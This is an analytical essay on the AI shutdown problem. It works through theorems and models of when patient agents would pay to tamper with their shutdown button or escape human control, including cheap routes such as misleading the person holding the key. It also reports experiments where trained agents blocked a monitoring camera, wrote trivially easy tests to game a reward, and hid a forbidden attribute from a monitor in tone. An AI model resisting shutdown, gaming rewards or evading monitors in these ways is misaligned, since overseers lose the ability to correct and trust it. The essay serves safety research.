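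### Whether a neutral agent satisfies Better Chances

In a shutdown-influencing state, a neutral agent doesn't need to violate Better Chances. Pressing the button ends the agent's life at once, so P contains only lives of one length and U contains only longer ones. The agent has no preference between P and U. Changing the chance of a press doesn't change what the agent can expect from a life of any given length, so it has no preference about that chance either. Both halves of the condition therefore hold.

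They needn't hold elsewhere. Thornley's rough description of the behaviour he wants is that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose we read this as giving short and long lives fixed, equal weights, and consider two invented lotteries:

- **X** gives a 90 per cent chance of a short life with 10 facts and a 10 per cent chance of a long life with none.
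- **Y** gives a 10 per cent chance of a short life with no facts and a 90 per cent chance of a long life with 9.

| Chance of X rather than Y | Average facts in a short life | Average facts in a long life | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The agent prefers X to Y, but it prefers a 50 per cent chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a 90 per cent chance of X, with Y otherwise. This violates the half of Better Chances that the First Theorem uses. In the 50 per cent mixture, most of the short lives come from X, where short lives go well, and most of the long lives come from Y, where long lives go well.

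The rigged button example relies on the same feature. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* defines neutrality so that, between two options with the same possible lengths, the agent takes the one that is better for some length and no worse for any. Rigging the button leaves the pressed total at 20 and raises the average unpressed total from 100 to 140, so if no possible length does worse, the definition requires the agent to rig it. A similar worry about agents with preferential gaps appears in the forum post on what makes the shutdown problem hard. Someone testing a neutral agent should check whether it tries to choose the circumstances of a press, as well as whether it gives something up to make a press less likely.

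### Thorstad's objection about lost performance

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful, and that the usefulness scores don't reflect this. He considers a grid where shutdown comes after two steps, or after five if the agent presses the delay button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time, and otherwise collects only what it can reach in two steps. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with others shut down after the same number of steps.

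He compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept the money. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does the best it can with a life of each length but overlooks that it could have had a longer one.

There is no upper limit on the loss. If the short life is worth 2 coins and the long one 1,000, the neutral agent gets 501 on average and the ordinary agent 1,000. With only two lengths, a perfectly neutral agent gets on average at least half the value of the better one. But if there were 100 lengths and only the longest were worth anything, it would get on average 1 per cent of that value.

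Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that their measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, which is closer to the total number of coins. They chose it because an agent that did well on the total would have to prefer to be shut down later, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that a neutral agent can be useful where shutdown is uncertain, because it will act like a maximiser that is sure it can't affect when it is shut down. They plan to test this but haven't yet.

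Thornley's argument is persuasive for jobs in which people decide how long the agent runs. A fact-finder doesn't have to keep itself running if its operators keep it on for as long as its work is worth having. Such an agent would lose little by being neutral, and the results with random choices between run lengths would be a poor measure of how well it did its job.

Thorstad's objection is stronger when the agent has to keep itself running. A neutral robot might not bother to recharge its battery, and a neutral assistant might not ask for another hour to finish a job. Designers could avoid some of this by counting only a press of the button as the end of a life. A life in which the battery went flat would then count as a long one in which the agent achieved very little, so the agent would have a good reason to recharge. Requests for more time are harder to exempt, because an agent might use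 such a request to talk its operators out of pressing the button.

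## How patience makes an agent pay to control its shutdown

The First Theorem covers only states where tampering with the button uses no resources. If tampering takes time or energy, the agent has what Thornley calls a resource-preserving reason not to do it.

The resources needed to disable the button can change what the fact-finder does. In the original example, it gained 32 facts on average by choosing Prevent. If disabling the button took as long as finding 40 facts, the agent would do better to choose Leave.

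Thornley uses the Third Theorem to argue against relying on these losses to protect the button, because an agent patient enough to be useful will often be willing to accept them.

### Lives as lists of utilities

The theorem assigns the agent a utility at each timestep, so a trajectory can be written as a list of numbers. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is the trajectory in which the fact-finder discovers 6 facts at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third because someone presses the button. Thornley doesn't assign shutdown a utility of its own, so the agent can like or dislike it to any degree.

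These lists are adequate only if the agent cares about nothing except its utilities and the time of shutdown, which Pareto Indifference guarantees.

Pareto Indifference excludes some agents that a designer might want. Suppose two lives can both be written as ⟨5, 30⟩. In one, the agent spent half of the first step disabling its button, and in the other it spent the same time waiting for a slow server. An agent with a terminal aversion to tampering would prefer the second life, so it would violate Pareto Indifference. If we instead count the aversion as a loss of utility at the step where the agent tampers, the two lists differ and the agent can satisfy the condition. But a patient agent may then accept that loss, like any other, to gain more utility later.

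### What counts as patience

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it gets its utility. It is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩, because both contain the same four numbers.

Thornley's theorem needs much less than this. Take a life ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i is the utility at some earlier step and j the utility at some later one. The letters a, b and c stand for whatever comes before, between and after these two steps, and any of them can be empty. Three more numbers describe the trades that the agent might make:

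- **e** is the amount of utility that changes hands at the earlier step.
- **k** is how many times over the agent gets e back later if it gives e up now.
- **l** is how many times over the agent loses e later if it takes an extra e now.

Minimal Patience says that there is at least one set of values, with e above zero, for which the agent prefers each of these lives to the one below it:

| Life | Utilities |
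|---|---|
| Saving | ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ |
| Ordinary | ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ |
| Borrowing | ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩ |

If e = 5 and k = l = 2, for example, the agent gives up 5 now to gain 10 later, and turns down an extra 5 now if taking it would mean losing 10 later. Patience is this same pair of preferences without specific values for e, k and l.

Minimal Patience is a very weak condition. An agent that valued utility at the next timestep only a thousandth as much as utility now could still satisfy it, by giving up 1 unit of utility now for 1,001 at the next timestep. Thornley says that an agent without even minimal patience would maximise utility at the next timestep and ignore everything after it. Since each action starts a new timestep, the agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

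### The proof

The proof compares an ordinary life, ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, with a shortened life, ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, which is the same until the end of b, when someone presses the button. An agent with complete preferences must prefer the longer life, prefer the shorter one or be indifferent between them.

To illustrate each case, suppose an agent adds up its utilities without discounting and gives shutdown a utility of zero. Let e be 5, k and l be 2, and i be 10, with a, b and c empty.

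Suppose first that the agent would get 20 at the second step by carrying on, so it prefers ⟨10, 20⟩, which totals 30, to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, which totals 10. Because it is patient, it also prefers ⟨5, 30⟩, which totals 35, to ⟨10, 20⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨5, 30⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It is therefore willing to lose 5 at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second.

If the second step would instead bring −30, perhaps because the fact-finder's records would get corrupted, the agent prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, −30⟩. Patience makes it prefer ⟨10, −30⟩, which totals −20, to ⟨15, −40⟩, which totals −25. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨15, −40⟩, so it will give up an extra 5 at the first step to cause shutdown at the second.

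An agent that expects 0 at the second step is indifferent between ⟨10, 0⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It prefers ⟨5, 10⟩ to ⟨10, 0⟩, so it also prefers ⟨5, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, which means it will give up 5 at the first step to avoid shutdown. It prefers ⟨10, 0⟩ to ⟨15, −10⟩, so it also prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨15, −10⟩, and will give up 5 at the first step to cause shutdown.

The indifferent agent gives something up to stay on only if it gains from doing so. It prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 0⟩, because ⟨5, 0⟩ means giving up 5 at the first step and gaining nothing at the second. In the other example, it gives something up because staying on lets it gain 10 at the second step. Similarly, the system in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* whose reward for shutting down matches what it expects from carrying on will accept shutdown if avoiding the button means giving up even a little.

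The same reasoning works for any values that make Patience true, which gives the Third Theorem. For an agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity, and for every set of values for which Patience is true, either

- the agent prefers the saving life to the shortened life, or
- it prefers the shortened life to the borrowing life.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent will give up the amount e, but an agent may be willing to give up much more. The agent in the example would give up any amount less than 30 at the first step to get 30 at the second instead of shutting down. Thornley notes that the losses and gains can also be spread over many steps, which complicates the notation but doesn't change the argument.

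### Where an agent could escape the proof

The proof uses Completeness only to rule out a preferential gap between carrying on and shutting down. Suppose the agent has such a gap between ⟨10, 20⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It still prefers ⟨5, 30⟩ to ⟨10, 20⟩, but that doesn't determine how it ranks ⟨5, 30⟩ against ⟨10, shutdown⟩.

This step of the argument doesn't apply to the agent that Thornley wants to train, because that agent has no preferences between lives of different lengths. It can still be perfectly patient about how to spread its work over a life of any given length, so designers who give up Completeness don't have to give up patience.

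A single gap isn't enough, though, because some improvements might close it. An agent with a gap between ⟨10, 20⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ might still prefer ⟨5, 30⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, or might start to prefer it once the 30 was raised to 3,000. Tests of such an agent should therefore include improvements as large as any it could meet in use.

Transitivity also has a larger role here than in the First Theorem, where it only replaced one lottery with another that the agent liked equally. In the Third Theorem, it sometimes has to link two strict preferences, so an agent with circular preferences could escape the theorem's conclusion. It might prefer ⟨5, 30⟩ to ⟨10, 20⟩, ⟨10, 20⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 30⟩. If it could choose only between ⟨10, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, 30⟩, it wouldn't pay to stay on. But if all three were available, it would like each one less than some other. Thornley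 assumes that agents reliably avoid such options, so the agent could choose none of them, which makes circular preferences a poor basis for a design.

### How the payment grows with patience

Discounting makes it possible to calculate how much an agent will pay. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of utility by a discount factor, δ, for each step of delay. If n steps separate the earlier step from the later one, the agent will give up e for a later gain of ke only if

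δⁿ × ke > e, which means k > 1/δⁿ.

By the same reasoning, it turns down the reverse trade only if l is greater than 1/δⁿ. For a delay of one step, k and l must exceed 2 at δ = 0.5, about 1.11 at δ = 0.9, and about 1.01 at δ = 0.99.

As k gets smaller, the agent will give up more for the same later gain. If the gain is 100, it will give up at most 100δⁿ.

| Discount factor | Gain of 100 one step away | Ten steps away | A hundred steps away |
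|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 90 | 35 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90 | 37 |

The agent is indifferent at exactly these amounts and pays only if the cost is lower. The same limits apply to an agent that wants to shut down to avoid a later loss of 100.

Thornley worries about this trade-off between patience and shutdownability. Developers need an agent patient enough to do slow groundwork for a good result, but that patience also makes it worthwhile for the agent to spend time gaining control of its shutdown button.

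In Thornley's example, a fact-finder can discover 50 facts now or 101 at the next step. He thinks an agent must prefer the 101 facts if it is to exceed even a low standard of usefulness. An agent that discounts the next step by a factor of δ has this preference only if 101δ > 50, so δ must be above about 0.495.

Suppose the agent also doesn't mind an extra step without any facts before it shuts down, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, so it must also prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up discovering 50 facts at the first step and use those resources to prevent shutdown at the second. At δ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and at δ = 0.99 as many as 99.

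The assumption about the extra step is reasonable for an ordinary fact-finder, but it doesn't hold for an agent with no preferences between lives of different lengths. Because ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is one step longer than ⟨50, shutdown⟩, that agent has a preferential gap between the two, and the example doesn't apply to it.

### When the agent expects to keep earning

In these examples, the agent would never pay more than the single later gain, however patient it is. An agent that expects to go on working indefinitely has no such limit. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a reward of r at every step while people can still switch it off. At each step, they switch it off with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead spend one step and pay a one-off cost C to permanently prevent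 people from switching it off.

If it stays under human control, its expected discounted reward is r/(1 − δ(1 − p)). If it escapes, it gets δr/(1 − δ) − C. It therefore gains by escaping if C is less than

δr/(1 − δ) − r/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With r at 1 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the limits are as follows.

| Discount factor | Value of staying under control | Value of escaping, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
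|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | none |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

Patience makes the agent care more about each future reward and also makes more future rewards count. When δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the most the agent would give up to control its shutdown becomes almost nineteen times as large.

The agent with δ = 0.9 wouldn't escape even if C were zero, because it would lose a step's reward while escaping, and that loss matters more to it than the small risk of shutdown. With C at zero, the agent can gain by escaping only if δ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1 per cent and about 0.67 when p is 25 per cent. An agent that is too impatient to escape when shutdown is unlikely may therefore start to do so if its operators become more likely to press the button.

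Saklakov assumes that an attempt to escape always succeeds. An agent that expected to fail some of the time would sacrifice less, so these limits are too high for most real attempts.

### The price of tampering

The Third Theorem describes an agent's preferences between trajectories, but it doesn't establish that the agent can bring each trajectory about. An agent may prefer ⟨5, 30⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩ but be unable to achieve ⟨5, 30⟩. Disabling the button might take so long that the best it could achieve was ⟨−50, 30⟩, or it might be unable to reach the button. A perfectly patient agent won't tamper with its button if every method it knows would make it worse off.

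In the published abstract, Thornley writes that the theorems "suggest" that agents meeting the conditions will often tamper, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The abstract of Thornley's earlier preprint had "show". The weaker verb suits the Third Theorem, which establishes how much an agent would be willing to give up but not how much tampering would require.

The theorem also compares lives that the agent is certain to get. In practice, tampering usually changes the odds that the button is pressed, and the agent loses something whether or not the attempt works. Suppose the undiscounted agent from the proof can give up 5 at the first step to lower the probability of shutdown at the second, where carrying on is worth 20.

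| Effect on the probability of shutdown | Expected total if it leaves the button alone | Expected total if it tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 | 20 | 17 |
| Lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 | 20 | 23 |
| Lowers it from 1 to 0 | 10 | 25 |

In all three rows, the agent prefers ⟨5, 20⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, but in the first row it leaves the button alone because tampering would lower the risk of shutdown by only a tenth. That reduction is worth 2 to the agent, and it would have to give up 5 to get it. The agent actually faces the choice the theorem describes only in the last row, where tampering turns certain shutdown into certain survival.

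For an agent that maximises expected discounted utility, the most it will pay is

δⁿ(g − f)(U − P),

where U and P are the values of what would follow without and with a press n steps later. The original fact-finder would pay up to 32 facts with no discounting. If the press were one step away, it would pay up to 28.8 at δ = 0.9 and 16 at δ = 0.5. If its operators had definitely decided to press the button and it could definitely stop them, it would pay up to 72 at δ = 0.9. Resource costs therefore protect the button least when the operators are most determined to use it, which was also a weakness of a finite aversion to tampering.

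Thornley says that the key question for an approach based on impatience is whether people can make sure that tampering would in fact always require the agent to give up more than it is willing to. This depends on the least demanding method the agent can find, which may require much less than the methods its designers have in mind. A robot might need all day to cut through a locked steel box, but only a few seconds to write a misleading message to the person with the key. A patient agent also has more reason to spend time looking for an easy method.

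### Patience and goals that favour shutdown

The Third Theorem doesn't predict whether an agent will make sacrifices to stay on or to be switched off. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that a patient agent will probably avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that training doesn't fully determine an agent's goal. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. An agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way during training as one whose goal was the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar treat each possible goal as a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state of the environment, and consider all the reward functions for which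 the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

They then put the agent in a state it never encountered in training. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep coming back to them. The agent collects the reward for a recurrent state on every visit, but the reward for shutdown only once.

Suppose the agent can reach a workshop on its second step and return to it every second step after that. With discounting, all these visits together are worth as much as

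δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²)

visits on the first step. This comes to 0.67 at δ = 0.5, 4.7 at δ = 0.9 and 49.7 at δ = 0.99. It passes 1 when δ is about 0.62.

The proof swaps the rewards for shutdown and the recurrent state, which in this example is the workshop. Suppose δ is 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 10, the workshop has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The discounted number of visits to the workshop is 4.7, so the workshop is worth 4.7 in total and the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and the workshop 47, so the agent stays on. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the swap always makes an agent that shut down stay on if the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. Below 1, the swap can fail. At δ = 0.5, the discounted number of visits is about 0.67. With rewards of 10 for shutdown and 8 for the workshop, the agent shuts down both before and after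 the swap, because even after it shutdown is worth 8 and the workshop only 6.7.

The swap doesn't change how the agent would have behaved in training, because none of the swapped states appeared there. So if δ is high enough for n recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that fit the training equally well and favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is half of them if there is one such state and 90 per cent if there are nine. The share rises with patience, because a more patient agent also cares about recurrent states that take longer to reach.

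Patience therefore has a different role in the two theorems. Thornley takes an agent's preferences as given and shows that a more patient agent will give up more to control its shutdown. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, patience increases the share of goals for which staying on is best. They also assume that no state has a negative reward, which excludes agents that, like the one in Thornley's proof, would rather be off than face a bad second step.

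Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, and Thorstad thinks it is where the argument fails. In his example, an agent comes across an albino snake. If the assumption were true, each extra option, such as using the snake to scare children, would make the agent less likely to walk away. Thorstad thinks that an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in a new setting too. He accepts that training may include too few such requests, but points out that this is a separate worry, which the theorem does not support.

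In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad makes a more general criticism of this style of counting, aimed at an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues on which Krakovna and Kramar build. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains so many states that, by the same kind of counting, most reward functions would favour going there. If a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and treat them as it treats shutdown, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of states. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can't learn much about its behaviour from what would happen if those values were rearranged.

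These objections seem right about the probability. A developer shouldn't infer from an agent's ability to reach nine recurrent states that it has a 90 per cent chance of resisting shutdown. The objections don't affect Thornley's theorem, which makes no assumption about how likely training is to produce any particular goal.

They also do not affect part of Krakovna and Kramar's proof. For an agent that maximises discounted reward, shutting down can be best only if the reward for shutdown is at least as large as the total discounted reward from repeatedly returning to any recurrent state it can reach. In the workshop example, the reward for shutdown must be at least 4.7 times the reward for one visit when δ = 0.9, and almost 50 times when δ = 0.99. A designer who wants a patient agent to prefer shutdown would therefore have to make the reward for shutdown very large, and the agent may then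 try to get its own button pressed.

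## Training impatient agents and what it costs

If patience makes an agent willing to make sacrifices to control its shutdown button, a designer might try to train an impatient one. Thornley suggests using a time-discounted reward, which would give the fact-finder more for facts it discovers early than for those it discovers late. But he worries about a trade-off between usefulness and shutdownability.

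Suppose an agent earns r at every step, expects to do so indefinitely, and learns that its operators will press the button at the next step. The most it would give up now to prevent the press is

rδ/(1 − δ),

which is also the value of escaping in Saklakov's model, before the cost.

To see how impatience affects usefulness, consider a project that gives the agent a reward of −1 on each of 20 steps, then a single positive reward on the next step. Without discounting, the project is worth starting if the final reward is above 20. With a discount factor of δ per step, the final reward must be above (1/δ²⁰ − 1)/(1 − δ).

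| Discount factor | Most the agent will pay to avoid shutdown at the next step | Smallest payoff that justifies the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | r | about 2.1 million |
| 0.9 | 9r | 72 |
| 0.99 | 99r | 22.3 |
| 0.999 | 999r | 20.2 |

Every row shows the trade-off, but some reductions in patience are much more worthwhile than others. Lowering δ from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the amount the agent will give up by a factor of ten and raises the payoff the project needs by only about 10 per cent. Lowering it again to 0.9 cuts that amount by a factor of eleven, but the agent then turns down any project with a payoff below 72. If no one needs a project longer than 20 steps, 0.99 looks like a sensible choice.

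Longer projects need more patience. If the project takes 200 steps instead of 20, an agent with δ = 0.99 won't start it for a reward of less than 646. An agent with δ = 0.999 will start it for 222, which is again about 11 per cent above the undiscounted total of 200. But the more patient agent will also give up as much as 999r to avoid shutdown. The amount an agent will give up to avoid shutdown therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the projects it is suited to.

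Impatience is also better at deterring slow preparation than last-minute attempts to prevent the press. If the press is 20 steps away, the agent with δ = 0.9 will give up only about 1.2r now to prevent it, compared with 9r when the press is one step away. It probably wouldn't spend weeks copying itself to other servers, but it might still send a misleading message on the final day, so operators of an impatient agent should worry most about fast methods.

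All these figures depend on how long a step lasts. At δ = 0.99, a gain is worth half as much if it comes about 69 steps later. That delay is just over a minute for an agent that acts every second, and more than two months for one that acts once a day.

### Caring only about the current episode

Discounting shrinks the value of distant gains but never reduces it to zero. At δ = 0.9, the agent will still give up 1 now for a gain of 38,000 a hundred steps later. A designer who worries about very large distant gains might prefer an agent that cares only about its current episode, a run of work with a fixed end. Such an agent gives full weight to gains before the end and none to gains after it.

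Suppose the fact-finder discovers 10 facts per step in an episode of 100 steps. If its operators are about to press the button after step 40, it stands to lose 600 facts, and it will give up almost that many to stay on. After step 99, it stands to lose only 10. It will give up nothing for an archive it could reach only after the episode, even one with a billion facts.

Within the episode, this agent is perfectly patient, and it has the most to gain from tampering near the start. Shorter episodes limit how much it can gain, but they also rule out long projects. At step 85, the agent won't begin a 20-step project, however large the payoff, because the payoff would come after the episode ends.

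The agent must also be unable to postpone the end of the episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show why in *MONA*, using a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed a block in front of the camera, which let it put both blocks in the hole.

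The camera is in effect an automatic shutdown button, and the agent blocked it so that it could stay on and earn more reward. The Third Theorem leads us to expect this of a patient agent, because the agent used time steps to block the camera before it gained anything from doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, while shorter ones made it depend more on a separate signal of which moves were promising. When they added noise to that signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons produced an agent that did the job and left the camera alone. But the researchers could find those horizons because they already knew what cheating would look like, and a designer who doesn't know how an agent might tamper couldn't find a safe horizon this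 way.

### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

The separate signal belongs to a training method that Farquhar and colleagues call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come later as well as for the immediate one. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. As far as training is concerned, the discount factor is zero.

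This offers an answer to Thornley's claim that an agent without even minimal patience would seem to be flailing. Suppose the fact-finder can spend a step either finding 10 facts or building an index that will help it find 100 later. If only immediate facts count, it will never build the index. But if an overseer sees that the index will be useful and gives 30 points of approval for building it, the agent will build it. Someone who counted its facts would then think it was patient, although it doesn't care about the next step at all.

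An agent that really had these preferences would also have no reason to keep itself running. A button press at the next step takes away only later rewards, which the agent ignores, so it has no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries, and the First Theorem doesn't apply. Approval can then break the tie. If the overseer gives nothing for disabling the button and 30 points for useful work, the agent will do the work.

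Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, in two further environments with two-step tasks. In one environment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

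In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten version alone. The researchers generated synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

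Neither task involved shutdown, and each lasted only two steps. But in both, the ordinarily trained model used its first step to make its second more rewarding, just as an agent that tampers with a button acts now to get more reward later. In the camera world, too, the fully short-sighted agent pushed one block into the hole and let the episode end.

MONA's drawback is that an agent trained with it learns only plans that look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch by other means.

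A designer might try to recover some of this lost performance by basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A frozen copy of the model completed each application, and approval depended on how the copy's decision turned out. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. They suggest that the overseer could instead consult a prediction market or a team of researchers, which would widen the range of plans the agent could learn. But traders in a market might predict that a plan would succeed without telling anyone that it relied on a hidden trick.

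MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it can't prevent cheating within a single step. These problems matter less for shutdown than they might seem to, because a short-sighted agent wouldn't attack its button in order to survive. It could still pass off an attack as maintenance if that earned it more approval than honest work, so an overseer can remove most of the temptation by giving honest work generous approval.

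Thornley seems right that an impatient agent left to itself would be useless, but an overseer can supply the foresight it lacks. How well the overseer can judge a plan then limits how useful the agent can be.

### Whether training sets the agent's own patience

Everything so far assumes that the agent's preferences match its training settings. But a discount factor in training, like a cap on training rewards, may not carry over to what the agent values.

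Suppose developers train the fact-finder with a discount factor of 0.5, and it often chooses between 50 facts now and 101 at the next step. Waiting is worth 50.5 in discounted reward, so it learns to wait. An agent whose own discount factor was 0.99 would also wait and earn the same reward, so developers couldn't distinguish the two agents by these choices. They would need to include choices with a smaller gain from waiting, such as 50 facts now or 60 at the next step, where the impatient agent takes the 50 and the patient one waits.

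Even then, the agent might learn a rule of thumb, such as "wait only if the number doubles". That rule fits every choice of this kind, but it doesn't determine whether the agent would wait 20 steps for a huge gain.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* mentions a high discount rate as one way to make an agent's objective encourage shutdown, even if that objective doesn't reflect human values. But the paper acknowledges that its model of agents with a known objective doesn't cover agents that learn a different objective from the one used in training. A proof that assumes an impatient objective therefore doesn't apply to an agent that has learned a patient one.

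Short episodes have the same weakness. An agent that can never trade a loss in one episode for a gain in the next gets no feedback on whether to make such trades. It might learn to find facts before the episode ends, or simply to find facts. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the agent can do something that helps it find facts after the episode ends.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the reward for multi-step cheating. They point out that language models trained only to predict the next word can still write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over a longer span. If developers have also given the model a "character", it may pursue plans that MONA training never rewarded. Before anyone applies a discount factor to it, an agent built from a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about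 saving, planning and waiting, and its patience may come from that writing.

### How patient language models are

Several recent studies have tried to measure language models' time preferences, mostly by offering them imaginary money. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and estimated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's answers.

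The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means a single interest rate explains every choice, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.98, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of 36 names made little difference.

An agent that applied these rates to its own work would be very patient. With steps of a year, an interest rate of i corresponds to δ = 1/(1 + i), and the formula for how much the agent would give up to avoid a permanent shutdown simplifies to r/i. At a rate of 11.4 per cent, that is almost nine years' worth of output, and at 3.8 per cent it is about 26 years' worth.

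The two kinds of choice are very different, however. The models were advising someone about money, and a sensible adviser knows roughly what interest a bank pays. A model could recommend waiting for $106 without caring whether anyone runs it again. Fish and colleagues leave open how far the measured rates apply in other contexts.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured models' impatience with a standard set of 27 questions that psychologists give to people. The test assumes that a sum A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, so a higher k means more impatience. The models had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a hundred days is worth at least $67 today to a model and about $43 to a person.

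This patience wasn't stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't consistently become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew, as a normal discounter would. Its results may differ from those of *EconEvals* partly because *EconEvals* tested leading commercial models, while *Sparks of Rationality* included small open ones.

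The shape of the discounting matters as well as its steepness. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports signs that language models discount hyperbolically, as in the formula with k, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat this as an open question. If they are right, a test over short delays could badly mislead a designer.

A hyperbolic agent might value a reward n steps away at 1/(1 + n) of what it would be worth now. Like an agent with δ = 0.5, it halves the value of a reward one step away. But the agent with δ = 0.5 will never give up more than r to avoid shutdown, while the hyperbolic agent will give up about 4.2r if it expects another 100 steps of work and 8.8r if it expects 10,000. This amount grows without limit as the agent expects to run for longer.

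Hyperbolic agents also change their minds as a choice approaches. Suppose this one can give up 10 at some step to stay on and gain 15 at the next. Ten steps earlier, the loss is worth 0.91 to it and the gain 1.25, so it wants to go ahead. When it reaches the choice, the loss is worth 10 and the gain only 7.5, so it declines. It would therefore have a reason to set up the tampering in advance, for example with a script that runs before it can change its mind.

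### Telling a model to be impatient

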